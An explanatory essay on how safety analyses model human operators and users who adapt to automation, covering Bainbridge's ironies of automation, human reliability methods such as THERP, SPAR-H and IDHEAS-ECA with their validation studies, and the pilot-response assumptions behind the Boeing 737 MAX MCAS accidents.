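# Modelling humans in safety analysis: operators and users who adapt to automation

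## Operators, users and automation as one system

Safety analysis identifies how a system could cause harm and what would prevent it. Most of the systems it covers include people, such as pilots, reactor operators, nurses and drivers. To judge whether such a system is safe, an analyst has to make assumptions about what those people will do. These assumptions are a model of human behaviour, whether they are expressed as a number, a line in a requirements document or a simulation. A model that is accurate when automation is introduced can be wrong a year later because people adapt to the automation. They learn what the machine does well, check it less and find shortcuts, and some forget how to do the work by hand.

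Automation here means any device or system that independently does a job a person used to do, such as a thermostat or an autopilot. The definition comes from FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the US aviation regulator's design standard.

### A pilot and an autopilot

When an airliner is in cruise, the aircraft is the process being controlled. Sensors measure its altitude, speed and attitude. The autopilot compares the measured altitude with the one the pilot has set and moves the control surfaces to reduce the difference. The sensors then measure the aircraft's response, and the cycle repeats many times a second. The pilot forms a slower loop around this one by reading the instruments, judging whether the flight is going as intended, changing settings, and occasionally disconnecting the autopilot to fly by hand.

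Engineers call the pilot's role supervisory control, which means setting goals for the automation, monitoring it and intervening, rather than acting on the process directly. In *Engineering a Safer World*, Leveson (2011) asks how a human monitor can tell that the computer is wrong if everything the monitor sees comes from that computer. A pilot who is supposed to catch autopilot errors therefore needs a connection to the sensors that does not go through the autopilot, and a pilot who is also the backup needs a similarly independent connection to the controls.

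Hazard analyses and safety cases both use this picture to make claims about safety. A hazard analysis is a systematic search for the ways the system could cause harm and for the constraints that would prevent it. For the airliner, one hazard is an unintended descent below safe height. The analyst examines each part of the loop for ways this could happen, such as a sensor reading high, the pilot entering the wrong altitude, or the autopilot dropping out of altitude hold without the pilot noticing. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. The airliner's safety case will include a premise like "if the autopilot disconnects, the pilot takes over in time". If that premise stops being true, the argument can fail even if the rest of it is sound.

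### The same person, a different task

How much the pilot has left to do depends on how the designer split the work. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) sets out a ten-level scale of automation for remotely controlled undersea vehicles, which other fields adopted. At the lowest level, the person does the whole job. Higher up, the computer offers options, and at a level above that it recommends one. Around the middle, it selects an action and carries it out only if the person approves. One level higher, it carries out the action unless the person stops it. At the top, it acts without asking and need not report what it did.

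Approving an action and stopping one are close together on the scale, but they are very different tasks for the pilot. If the autopilot waits for her approval, her inattention delays the action. If it proceeds unless she objects, she has to notice the action, understand it and object in time, and the action goes ahead if she is inattentive. Flying by hand is a third task, which occupies her eyes and hands continuously.

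A single level of automation is also too coarse to describe a whole aircraft. Automation can gather information, analyse it, choose an action or carry one out, and a designer can set the level separately for each function. A traffic display gathers information and leaves the choice of action to the pilot, while altitude hold carries out an action. When designers compare such options, they usually consider how each will affect the person's workload, awareness of the situation, checking and skill.

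Researchers disagree about whether those effects can be predicted from the level of automation alone. Jamieson and Skraaning, who spent twenty years on realistic simulator studies of complex process control, report that human factors models (models of how people work with machines) have been of little use there for predicting performance. That seems a good reason to treat the level as a description of the person's task, and to seek other evidence of how well she will do it.

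### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is the best-known account of how automation affects the operators who remain. It deals mainly with process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Bainbridge argues that designers regard operators as unreliable and inefficient and want to remove them, but that designers' own errors can be a major source of operating problems. Designers can also automate only the tasks they know how to specify, which usually leaves operators with an arbitrary collection of difficult ones. Operators also take on two new duties, monitoring the automation and taking over when it fails.

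Bainbridge cites Mackworth's 1950 report on vigilance experiments to argue that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. The plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms fail. Managers can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Operators also cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules correctly, because the company installed it to make decisions faster than a person can, using more variables. They can only judge whether the results look acceptable, and if the company automated because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear how far that check can be relied on.

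Monitoring an automated process leaves operators poorly prepared to take it over. Experienced process operators bring a plant to a new setting smoothly and with few actions, while inexperienced ones make it oscillate around the target. The fine parts of manual skill, gain and timing, fade without use, so an expert who has spent a long time monitoring may control the process like a beginner. If the process starts to oscillate when she takes over, she cannot easily tell whether the plant is faulty or her own control is poor. She also lacks the current mental picture of the plant that a manual operator has. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour before their shift to build that picture, but there is no time to do this after a sudden failure. Because something has usually gone wrong by the time a takeover is necessary, the operator then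 needs more skill and a lighter workload than average.

Operators develop the knowledge needed to handle an unusual fault only by using it and getting feedback on what worked, and automation takes away those opportunities. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would not have. This led to what she called perhaps the final irony, that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in training that person.

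She still sees a role for automation. Where shutdown is simple and cheap, she recommends making it automatic. Where a failure unfolds within seconds, she wants a reliable automatic response. If nobody can build one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she says the plant should not be built. Some systems, such as an aircraft in flight, cannot simply be switched off. For these she proposes that operators take hands-on control for a short period in every shift or practise on a simulator, though she concedes that no simulator can present a fault that nobody has thought of.

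The paper bases its argument on other people's experiments, several of them small, and does not measure how fast skill fades or how often takeovers fail. Its core argument has nevertheless held up. Strauch's 2017 tribute, which reuses her title, *Ironies of Automation*, reviews later accidents and finds her concerns still unresolved. It also recalls an earlier experiment by Wickens and Kessel, in which people who controlled a system by hand detected its failures better than people who monitored automation doing the same work. Leveson adds a qualification, citing experiments by Swaanenburg and colleagues in which supervisors did not normally wait for alarms. People do look for early signs of trouble if the displays give them the information to do so.

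### The fixed-human model

Unlike Bainbridge's account of the operator, the safety case's premise that "the pilot takes over in time" does not depend on how long the pilot has flown with this autopilot or how often it has failed. A safety model is a fixed-human model if its description of human behaviour is set once and does not depend on experience with the system.

Before about 1980, according to Strauch, researchers generally assumed they could predict an operator's performance much as they predicted that of the mechanical parts. In one early model, a fighter pilot launching a missile remembers the correct sequence of subtasks and carries it out. Other researchers treated the operator as a servomechanism, a device that corrects its own error. A few modelled learning, but only in manual control tasks, where a person steers the machine, whereas the operator Bainbridge describes mostly watches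 it.

Engineers have good reasons to treat human behaviour as constant, starting with the fact that a constant is easy to use in a calculation. Analysts can also test it by checking whether a sample of pilots in a simulator respond as assumed, and regulators can see the assumption and ask for the evidence behind it. A model in which pilots' behaviour depends on their experience with the machine needs data that usually do not exist before the machine enters service. It also has more adjustable parameters, so a developer who wants a particular result can more easily tune the model to produce it.

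Treating the human error probability as constant can overstate the benefit of more reliable automation, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose an autopilot fails at a rate *f* of once in 10,000 flight hours, and the pilot fails to recover with probability *p* = 0.01. Unrecovered failures then occur at the rate *f* × *p*, or once in a million hours. If the manufacturer improves the autopilot so that it fails once in 100,000 hours, and *p* stays constant, unrecovered failures become ten times rarer. But the pilot now meets a tenth as many failures, so she practises less and probably watches less closely. If *p* rises to 0.05, unrecovered failures are only halved, and if it rises to 0.1, they are as frequent as before. Bainbridge argues that *p* depends on *f*, which a fixed-human model ignores, but her paper does not give the size of the effect.

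### How fast people change

"People adapt" is too vague to put into an analysis, because the changes run on very different clocks. It helps to separate three.

Over seconds to minutes, a pilot's awareness of the flight and her way of working can both change. She is more aware of what is happening when she is flying the aircraft herself, and she works differently as her workload changes. Bainbridge reports one study in which pilots said that, with the autopilot on, they planned less deeply when the abnormality was in the environment and more deeply when it was in the aircraft. She also quotes Sinaiko's observation that people let a computer do most of the work when loads were light and overrode it much more often when loads were heavy. Automation added to help at busy moments may therefore be overridden at those moments.

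Over days to months, operators change how much they rely on automation and form new habits. After a long run of acceptable performance, they stop monitoring effectively, which later research calls complacency. They can also come to use the automation less. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where managers had to be present on the night shift, or the operators switched the process to manual. Leveson gives the example of a warning light on a high-energy power unit. The hazard analysis assumes that workers look at the light before they open the door, but they may work around it if it slows them down. She recommends writing the assumption down and having the operations team audit it.

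Over months to years, people's skills can decay and their preferences can change. The FAA standard warns that a less active role may slow a person's response in an emergency and, over the long term, cause her to lose knowledge or skills. Leveson observes that drivers' goals and motivation may also shift over time. Operators whom automation has reduced to monitoring may care about the job differently than they did when their skill gave them status.

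The timescales on which automation affects pilots are not independent. A pilot can form a habit of leaving the autopilot on in a few months, and then lose flying skill over the following years for lack of practice. These timescales matter most for testing. An afternoon in a simulator can measure how quickly a pilot regains awareness, but it can show the effects of two years with a machine that hardly ever fails only if the experimenters recruit pilots who have already had those two years.

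### Operators and users

So far the person in the loop has been an operator, someone with a defined duty to control or supervise the system. Airlines select and train pilots, give them procedures and retest them at intervals. These measures keep pilots' behaviour steady, which is a large part of why it is not absurd to model that behaviour as fixed. If a pilot's skills fade, a recurrent check may reveal it.

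*The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that the discipline treats variability in human performance as a liability to suppress through training, procedures, design and automation, even though few of those measures would work without that variability. Bainbridge had earlier argued that, because procedures cannot cover every case, it is odd to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to supply the intelligence. An analyst who assumes perfectly uniform operators leaves out the improvisation that the safety case may depend on in an emergency.

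A user is anyone who uses the system, with or without training or a duty to supervise it. This includes operators, but most users are not operators. The owner of a car with cruise control, for example, may never have opened the manual. Nobody selected her for vigilance, and nobody will check later whether she still brakes in time. She learns by trying things. Leveson, following work by Thomas, contrasts the cruise control's algorithm, which stays essentially as designed apart from periodic updates, with the driver's, which changes as she learns what the car does and how to get the most out of it. Her adaptation is the same kind of process as an operator's in a control room, but with far fewer constraints on it.

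Bainbridge's remedies, which include hands-on practice in every shift, simulator sessions and designed alarms, require an employer who can schedule the practice and pay for the simulator. But the change of role she described also affects users who have no such employer. *Ironies of Generative AI*, a review of systems that produce text and code on request, finds the same pattern in everyday work such as programming and writing, where people move from producing the work to evaluating it, and the automation tends to make easy tasks easier and hard ones harder. A programmer checking generated code is in some respects supervising automation, often without a supervisor's training or any agreed standard for how closely to check.

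## Human error as a probability

In the invented autopilot example, the pilot failed to recover with probability *p* = 0.01. Human reliability analysis produces numbers like this, called human error probabilities. Each is the estimated chance that a person fails at a defined task in a defined context. The field developed around nuclear weapons and then nuclear power, where a plant's risk assessment needs a probability for every event that could contribute to an accident, including the crew's failure to take a required action.

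### Putting the crew into the tree

An analyst can use an event tree to model a reactor losing the water supply to its steam generators, which carry heat away from the core. The tree starts from this loss and branches at each safeguard. The first branch is whether the backup pumps deliver water. If they don't, the next is whether the crew starts "bleed and feed" in time. Bleed and feed means opening relief valves and starting the safety injection pumps, so that fresh coolant flows through the reactor. Each path through the tree ends with the core safe or damaged.

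A fault tree instead works back from one failure, such as "no water reaches the steam generators", through AND and OR gates to the combinations of causes that could produce it. In either kind of tree, a failure by the crew is an event with a probability, just like a failure of the pump. The crew's failure is usually called a human failure event.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the plant loses its feedwater once in ten years, the backup pumps then fail one time in 1,000, and the crew then fails one time in 100. This sequence would damage the core once in a million years. If the crew actually fails one time in 10, the true figure is once in 100,000 years, and better data on the pumps would not reveal the mistake.

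### From THERP to SPAR-H

The oldest method still in wide use is THERP, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction. Alan Swain and his colleagues at Sandia began collecting human performance data in the 1960s to support the assembly of nuclear weapons. Swain and Guttmann published the final version for power plants in 1983, as Sandia National Laboratories' *Handbook of human-reliability analysis with emphasis on nuclear power plant applications*. A THERP analyst breaks a task into small steps, such as reading a gauge or turning a switch, looks up an error probability for each in a table, adjusts it for the conditions, and combines the results. The handbook was also meant to help users recognise equipment and procedures that make mistakes more likely.

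SPAR-H, the Standardized Plant Analysis Risk-Human Reliability Analysis method, is much quicker to use. Gertman and colleagues set out the current version in 2005 in NUREG/CR-6883, a report for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The analyst starts from a nominal value, 0.01 for diagnosis or 0.001 for action, and multiplies it by ratings of the conditions. "Diagnosis" covers all the thinking involved, including the decision to act. According to *SPAR-H Step-by-Step Guidance* (Whaley, Kelly and colleagues, 2011), the action value reflects error rates for tasks like pressing a button. The guidance recommends including both diagnosis and action by default, because very few events in a plant model involve action without thought.

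The conditions are eight performance shaping factors. For diagnosis, these are the ratings that make failure more likely:

| Factor | Ratings that raise the error probability |
|---|---|
| Available time | barely adequate ×10; inadequate, failure certain |
| Stress | high ×2; extreme ×5 |
| Complexity | moderate ×2; high ×5 |
| Experience and training | low ×10 |
| Procedures | poor ×5; incomplete ×20; not available ×50 |
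| Ergonomics and displays | poor ×10; missing or misleading ×50 |
| Fitness for duty | degraded ×5; unfit, failure certain |
| Work processes | poor ×2 |

A nominal rating multiplies the probability by 1, and most factors also have a favourable rating that lowers it. Boring and Blackman describe the typical pattern as three steps, from nominal through degraded to severely degraded performance.

Say a crew must diagnose a fault under high stress (×2), in a highly complex situation (×5), with poor displays (×10). The combined multiplier *F* is 100. Multiplying the nominal value *N* = 0.01 by 100 gives exactly 1, or certain failure, and one more bad rating would push the "probability" above 1. SPAR-H therefore has a correction:

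HEP = *N*·*F* / (*N*·(*F* − 1) + 1)

With these numbers, the formula gives 1 / 1.99, or about 0.50. It multiplies the odds of failure by *F*, rather than the probability, so the resulting probability can never exceed 1. Here, the nominal odds of 1 to 99 become 100 to 99.

If the same three conditions also hamper the action, *N* is 0.001 and the corrected result is about 0.09. The crew fails if either part fails, so the analyst adds the two probabilities and subtracts their product, which gives about 0.55.

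The 2005 worksheets require the correction only when three or more factors are unfavourable. With only the complexity and display ratings, the uncorrected error probability for diagnosis is 0.01 × 50 = 0.5. Adding high stress triggers the correction, so the probability barely changes even though conditions are worse.

Much of the analyst's work is deciding which ratings to apply. Whaley and colleagues tell analysts to leave a factor at nominal unless they have enough information to rate it and it drives performance in the event. They also warn against counting one difficulty twice. If the crew's main problem is having only five minutes to act, the analyst should penalise available time but not also penalise complexity for the same reason.

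They also set a minimum of 0.00001 for the probability of a single event. They argue that a man in his forties dies of a heart attack at a rate of roughly one in a million per hour, so an error probability of one in a million would make the operator about as likely to err as to die of a heart attack during an hour at the controls. At that level, many causes that the analyst left out start to matter. Having plenty of time does not remove the problem either, since the operators at Three Mile Island had hours and still made mistakes.

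### When one failure makes the next more likely

Plants often have a second person check the first person's work. If the operator errs one time in 100 and the checker misses an error one time in 100, an error gets through once in 10,000 tries only if the two failures are independent. But people who share an office, a set of instruments and a theory about what is going on are often wrong together.

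THERP has five levels of dependence, which SPAR-H adopted. If *P* is the probability that the second person would fail on her own, the formulas give her probability of failing once the first person already has:

| Dependence | Formula | With *P* = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | *P* | 0.01 |
| Low | (1 + 19*P*)/20 | 0.06 |
| Moderate | (1 + 6*P*)/7 | 0.15 |
| High | (1 + *P*)/2 | 0.505 |
| Complete | 1 | 1 |

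Under high dependence, the checker misses about half of the operator's errors. An error gets past both of them about once in 200 tries, fifty times as often as simple multiplication gives. A more careful checker hardly helps. Cutting *P*, her failure probability when she works independently, from 0.01 to 0.001 lowers her conditional failure probability from 0.505 to 0.5005. Making her check less dependent on the operator's work would help more.

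THERP requires analysts to justify any claim that errors are independent. For SPAR-H, Whaley and colleagues instead require analysts to justify any claim of dependence, because SPAR-H events are whole tasks, whereas THERP deals with individual button presses. They attribute dependence to a shared or persistent mindset, in which a crew misunderstands the state of the plant and every decision based on that misunderstanding goes wrong. Misleading feedback, masked symptoms and resemblance to a familiar situation can all sustain the misunderstanding, and new information from any source can correct it.

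SPAR-H's special rule for repeated checks sets dependence to at least moderate for the third error in a sequence and at least high for the fourth. Whaley and colleagues thought analysts had been applying the rule too widely. They limit it to cases where the checker stands over the operator's shoulder and their relationship makes agreement likely, such as when the two know and trust each other and check without a form.

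These formulas let one failure change a person's performance later in the same accident. They don't account for how ten uneventful years before the accident might have changed it, so they don't solve the fixed-human problem.

### IDHEAS-ECA

By the 2010s there were about fifty methods of human reliability analysis, and the NRC's commissioners had asked for either a single model or guidance on when to use each method. The staff's current response is *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Event and Condition Assessment (IDHEAS-ECA)*, published in 2022. It covers work that older methods did not, such as deploying portable emergency equipment outside the control room.

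Where SPAR-H has two categories, diagnosis and action, IDHEAS-ECA has five "macrocognitive functions":

- detection, which is noticing cues or gathering information;
- understanding, which is fitting that information to one's mental model of the situation;
- decision-making;
- action execution;
- coordination between teams.

A human action fails if any function it requires fails. The analyst writes a narrative of the scenario, defines the human failure events, picks out the critical tasks in each, and decides which of the five functions could fail in each task. Twenty performance-influencing factors, grouped under environment, system, personnel and task, then describe the context. The analyst uses them to derive an error probability for each function and adds these probabilities up.

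A separate calculation covers the possibility that a crew does everything right but finishes too late. The analyst assigns one distribution to the time available and another to the time required, then works out the probability that the time required exceeds the time available. The overall human error probability combines the results of both calculations. This approach improves on SPAR-H's time ratings, which have hard boundaries. Whaley and colleagues warned analysts not to take SPAR-H's 30-minute threshold for "extra time" too literally.

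The evidence has also changed. Xing, Chang and DeJesus Segarra describe the data behind the method in a draft report, *Integrated Human Event Analysis System for Human Reliability Data (IDHEAS-DATA)*. They concede that many conventional methods never had a strong basis in data, and that the resulting uncertainties are sometimes large enough to affect the reliability of regulatory decisions. They collected error rates from simulators, plant operations, laboratory experiments and other industries, and sorted them into 27 tables. Pooling compensates for the scarcity of nuclear data, but it assumes that an error rate from one kind of work applies to another.

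### Testing the predictions on real crews

For decades analysts had little way of knowing whether these numbers were right. Two large studies had analysts predict how crews would perform in a simulator, then compared the predictions with what the crews did.

The NRC's *The International HRA Empirical Study* (2014) reports on the first study, which used a full-scope research simulator at Halden in Norway and involved organisations from ten countries. It assesses fourteen sets of predictions, made with methods including THERP variants and SPAR-H. Fourteen crews faced two kinds of accident, a ruptured steam generator tube and a total loss of feedwater, each in a simple and a complicated version.

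The complicated loss of feedwater was a trap. The crew should start bleed and feed when the water level falls below 12% in two of the three steam generators. The experimenters made two of the three level indicators stick slightly above 12% while the true level fell to zero, so a crew that followed the criterion literally would never have started. All ten crews observed in this scenario nonetheless began bleed and feed, at the latest within 25 minutes of the steam generators running dry, as *Assessment of HRA Method Predictions against Operating Crew Performance* reports. People who disbelieve an instrument can rescue a procedure that depends on it. (Crews in a simulator do, however, have every reason to expect that something is about to break.)

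In the Halden study, different methods gave widely different predictions for the same event. It was hard to tell whether the methods or the analysts were responsible, because only one team used each method, with one exception. The second study, described in *Lessons Learned from the US HRA Empirical Study* (Liao, Forester and colleagues, 2014), fixed this by assigning two teams to each of SPAR-H, ATHEANA, ASEP and a method from the Electric Power Research Institute. A ninth team used a hybrid method. The teams visited the American plant, interviewed its training staff and watched a crew in a training scenario before making their predictions. Four crews of five licensed operators then went through three scenarios on the plant's training simulator.

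| What the crew had to do | Crews that failed |
|---|---|
| Protect the coolant pumps' seals after losing their cooling, amid many alarms | 4 of 4 |
| Isolate a ruptured steam generator just after a loss of feedwater | 3 of 4 |
| Start bleed and feed although a flow meter falsely showed full flow | 0 of 4 |
| Isolate a ruptured steam generator with no complications | 0 of 3 |

The second and fourth rows describe nearly the same task. In the harder case, the crew had about 40 minutes and was still dealing with the previous emergency. In the easier case, it had two to three hours.

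Most methods ranked the events correctly by difficulty, apart from some confusion between the hardest two. For most events, teams using the same method gave estimates within about a factor of ten of each other. The two teams using SPAR-H agreed less well than the pairs using the other three methods. Many teams underestimated the error probability for the hardest event, which every crew failed, either because they had not worked out how the scenario would unfold or because they drew the wrong conclusions from their interviews. Estimates also varied widely for the easiest event, which Liao and colleagues take as a sign that analysts do not agree on the error probability under good conditions.

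A tenfold difference between two teams with the same handbook and the same plant visit was encouraging by the field's standards, and the predictions varied less than in the Halden study for every event except the easiest. Liao and colleagues suggest that some analysts had learned from the earlier study, and that American teams may be better at predicting American crews. They trace much of the remaining disagreement to decisions that the handbooks leave open, such as whether to give the crew credit for catching its own mistake. When a method had no factor for a difficulty, some analysts stretched its other factors to cover it. A more detailed analysis of the scenario did not reliably lead to better numbers.

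The studies could test whether analysts understood what makes a task hard, but the samples were so small that they could barely test the probabilities themselves. When no crew fails, the statistical interval for the true error probability spans about three orders of magnitude and excludes only values above roughly 0.1. Showing with 95% confidence that an error probability is below 0.001 would take about 3,000 runs without a failure. In several cases the success criteria were also stricter than a normal risk assessment would use, and some crews that "failed" went on to finish the task and bring the plant under control. The failure rates in the table therefore can't be used to estimate how often crews lose control of real plants.

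The crews also differed a lot. They took different routes through the same procedures, and small early differences led to different plant conditions later. They divided tasks and made decisions differently, and most human reliability analyses leave out that kind of variation.

### What the calculation holds constant

In human reliability analysis, the probability of error depends on how the analyst rates stress, training, displays, procedures and colleagues. An assessor can challenge each rating separately, which is harder with a flat assumption, such as that 737 MAX pilots would counter a fault within seconds. However, the analyst rates each factor only once for a given event, and no term in the calculation links the rating to the automation's reliability.

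In the autopilot example, a SPAR-H analyst who rated all eight factors for the pilot's diagnosis as nominal would get an error probability of 0.01. Making the autopilot more reliable does not by itself change any of these ratings, so the analyst would keep the 0.01 and report the full tenfold gain.

SPAR-H links a machine's track record to a person's behaviour in one case. Whaley and colleagues allow the worst display rating, "missing or misleading", when an instrument has been unreliable for so long that operators ignore it even when it is correct. SPAR-H has no corresponding rating for an instrument that has been right for so long that nobody checks it. An analyst can include distraction, boredom or overconfidence under fitness for duty, but has to think of them unprompted and decide how much they matter.

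### Re-rating and simulation

Analysts can re-rate the factors when circumstances change, and the SPAR-H guidance gives them grounds to. Whaley and colleagues allow a "low" training rating for operators who rarely rehearse the skills a situation demands, even if they have years of experience. For diagnosis, that rating multiplies the error probability by ten, which raises it from 0.01 to 0.1 for the pilot with the improved autopilot and cancels the whole gain. SPAR-H has no rating between "nominal" and "low", so the analyst's choice between them decides whether the new autopilot is rated ten times safer or no safer. The choice also depends on somebody noticing that the pilot practises less than she used to, and if nobody reopens the risk assessment, it will still be based on her skills from several years ago.

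Dynamic human reliability analysis simulates the plant and the crew together, step by step, rather than assigning one rating to the whole event. At each step, the simulated crew takes in some of the available information, updates its picture of the plant, and chooses an action, which changes the plant and what the crew sees next. The crew's stress and workload can also change during a run. The analyst runs the simulation many times with different equipment failures and response times, and uses the share of runs that end badly as the probability. Two programs that do this are ADS-IDAC, developed largely at the University of Maryland, and HUNTER, from Idaho National Laboratory.

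Simulation can represent some of the Halden crews' behaviour that a static tree cannot, especially how an early delay changes everything after it. But the simulated scenario usually lasts minutes or hours, and each run starts with a crew whose skills and habits the modeller has set. So it captures adaptation during the emergency, but not the change that worries Bainbridge, which happens over the uneventful years before it. A modeller could make the crew's starting skill and alertness depend on how often the automation has failed, but someone would have to specify that relationship.

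Computerised control rooms make that curve more useful and harder to measure. IDHEAS-ECA includes a factor for how transparent the plant's instruments and control systems are to the crew, so an analyst can at least raise the estimated error probability when the crew cannot see how the automation works. But Xing and colleagues list digital instrumentation and control among the technologies for which many conventional methods lack data. To measure the curve, researchers would need far more crews than the two simulator studies had, with years of experience on systems of differing reliability.

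## Assumptions about human response in aircraft and car safety

Human reliability analysts assign a probability to a crew's failure. Aircraft manufacturers usually make the simpler assumption that pilots will respond correctly to a fault, and then work out how bad the fault would be. This assumption affects how serious they judge the fault to be, and therefore how much engineering goes into preventing it.

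### How an assumed response sets a requirement

Manufacturers make this assumption in a functional hazard assessment, an early step in designing an aircraft system. Analysts list what the system does and how each function could fail in each phase of flight. They describe how each failure would affect the aircraft, the passengers and the crew, and classify its severity as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. A major failure might leave the crew with more work or less control, while a catastrophic one would normally destroy the aircraft.

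The more severe the failure, the rarer it has to be. The usual limits per flight hour are about one in 100,000 for a major failure, one in 10 million for a hazardous one and one in a billion for a catastrophic one. No single fault may cause a catastrophic failure, however rare the fault is.

Suppose the motor that adjusts an airliner's tail starts pushing the nose down on its own. If the pilot notices and stops it within seconds, her workload rises briefly and the failure is classed as major. If she doesn't, the aircraft may hit the ground, and the failure is classed as catastrophic. The analyst's assumption about the pilot's response therefore changes the permitted failure rate by a factor of 10,000, and can determine whether the design needs a second sensor. A wrong probability in a reactor's event tree makes the calculated risk wrong, whereas a wrong assumption here can lead designers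 to leave out a safeguard.

### MCAS and the "major" classification

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, a false sensor reading caused the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to push the nose down repeatedly. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, examines how Boeing had assessed this hazard. The NTSB can make recommendations to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) but cannot order changes.

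Boeing added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines and their housings tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. MCAS worked only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the angle of attack measured by a single sensor passed a threshold, MCAS moved the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds later.

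Boeing told the NTSB that it had relied on four assumptions about pilots:

- They readily recognise an uncommanded movement and can counter it by using the flight controls in the normal way, without a special procedure.
- They need no exceptional skill or strength to do so.
- They act immediately to relieve heavy control forces, by re-trimming or by changing the aircraft's configuration or flight conditions.
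- They follow the emergency procedures they have learned by heart.

Boeing used these assumptions for flight controls on all its models, and they were consistent with FAA rules and guidance. The FAA's flight test guide stated that heavy control forces after a failure need not be treated as prolonged, because the pilot would immediately trim them away.

Boeing classified unintended stabiliser movement by MCAS in normal flight as "major" because it expected pilots to notice and correct it. They would notice the trim wheel turning, the flight path changing or the control column getting heavier, and could level the aircraft with the column alone or with trim. If the movement continued, they would recognise a "runaway stabiliser" and follow the procedure for it, which includes using two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim motor. A "catastrophic" classification would have ruled out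 a design in which one faulty sensor could cause the failure.

Boeing also tested the pilots' response in an engineering simulator. It moved the stabiliser as fast and for as long as MCAS would have, and the pilots felt the column forces and saw the trim wheel turn and the nose drop. But Boeing did not simulate the faulty sensor that might cause the movement. On a real MAX, a falsely high angle-of-attack reading also sets off the stick shaker, which vibrates the control column to warn of a stall, and triggers alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings differ between the two sides of the cockpit. The test therefore showed how pilots respond when a moving stabiliser is the only thing wrong. When Boeing revised MCAS for low-speed flight in March 2016, it had pilots evaluate the hazards in a simulator again and kept the same classification.

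### What the three crews did

Three crews encountered the fault in service. The first had a Lion Air 737 MAX on the flight immediately before its fatal one. The stick shaker ran for the whole flight. After countering several nose-down movements, the crew noticed that the aircraft was trimming itself, and the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the trim motor. He then switched the motor back on, the problem returned almost immediately, and he switched it off again. The crew worked through three checklists and used manual trim for the rest of the flight.

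On the next flight, Lion Air 610, a different crew was flying, and the left and right sensors again disagreed by 20 degrees. The first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude, and later its speed, as shown on radar. The crew countered the first nose-down movements, extended the flaps for almost two minutes, then retracted them. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in the next six minutes. The pilots trimmed the nose back up each time, but not fully the last few times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea.

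Four months before Ethiopian Airlines 302 crashed, the FAA had ordered a change to the MAX flight manual. The new text described the effects of a false angle-of-attack reading and told pilots to leave the stabiliser trim switches in cutout. The captain partly countered the first MCAS stabiliser movement and fully countered the second, and the crew then discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them. This was close to the response Boeing had assumed. However, the aircraft was still out of trim, so they had to keep pulling on the column to hold it level. The flight recorder showed brief electric trim inputs about half a minute before impact, which suggests that somebody had switched the trim motor back on. MCAS then moved the stabiliser again.

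According to the NTSB, none of the three crews responded as Boeing had assumed, including the crew that landed safely. The way the stabiliser moved may have contributed. Boeing had expected pilots to recognise a continuous runaway, but on these flights the stabiliser moved for about ten seconds, stopped, and started again after the pilots had trimmed against it. The NTSB put more weight on the accompanying alerts, which increased the crews' workload and made it harder to tell which procedure to do first.

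The NTSB acknowledges that a pilot's training and previous experience affect how well she responds, but says experts generally expect designers to limit the consequences of any error she makes. It made seven recommendations to the FAA. Some would require Boeing and other airliner makers to consider every alert that might accompany a fault when they assume that pilots will respond immediately and correctly. The NTSB also asks the FAA to develop validated methods for testing such assumptions and write them into its rules, and to do the same for cockpit tools that show pilots which action matters most. The remaining recommendation is to notify foreign regulators.

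A joint FAA and industry study had already concluded in 2002 that there was no way to evaluate the probability of human error in operating a particular design, and that the qualitative methods were not very satisfactory either.

### The four-second pilot

Engineers appear to have taken an "immediate" pilot response to mean one within about four seconds. *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023), a General Aviation Manufacturers Association review of the reports that followed the accidents, traces this figure to FAA guidance for test pilots. The guidance told them to wait before correcting a deliberate fault, allowing at least one second for recognition and one to three for reaction. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel that examined the MAX's certification, found that manufacturers seemed to be using these delays as a design assumption about ordinary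 pilots, and could not identify any studies that supported them. Test pilots also know which fault is coming and what to do about it, whereas airline pilots on a routine flight expect nothing to go wrong.

Cardosi, Yahoodik and Lennertz (2024), in *Human Factors Information and Processes*, collected the measurements they could find for the FAA:

| Situation in the simulator | Pilots' response |
|---|---|
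| Alert that calls for immediate action | 8–11 seconds: 2–3 to detect it, 5–6 to decide, 1–2 to start acting |
| Instruction from the collision-avoidance system | 1–7 seconds |
| The same, with a warning 40 seconds earlier and repeated practice | under 2 seconds |
| Automation levels the aircraft off during a commanded descent | 18 seconds on average for the 7 pilots of 16 who resolved it |

The collision-avoidance system gives pilots instructions, so they have little to diagnose. In the last case, they had to work out why the automation was not following their input. Nine pilots failed to do so, which is more important than the 18-second average, since that average includes only those who succeeded. When the experimenters added a cue showing the conflict between the pilot's input and the automation, all the pilots responded correctly.

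Cardosi and colleagues treat simulator results as a best case, because fatigue, workload and many other factors can slow a crew on a real flight. They also warn against applying one group's response times to another group. In *Managing the Unexpected*, Werfelman (2023) describes a small study in which airline pilots took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to signs of unreliable airspeed.

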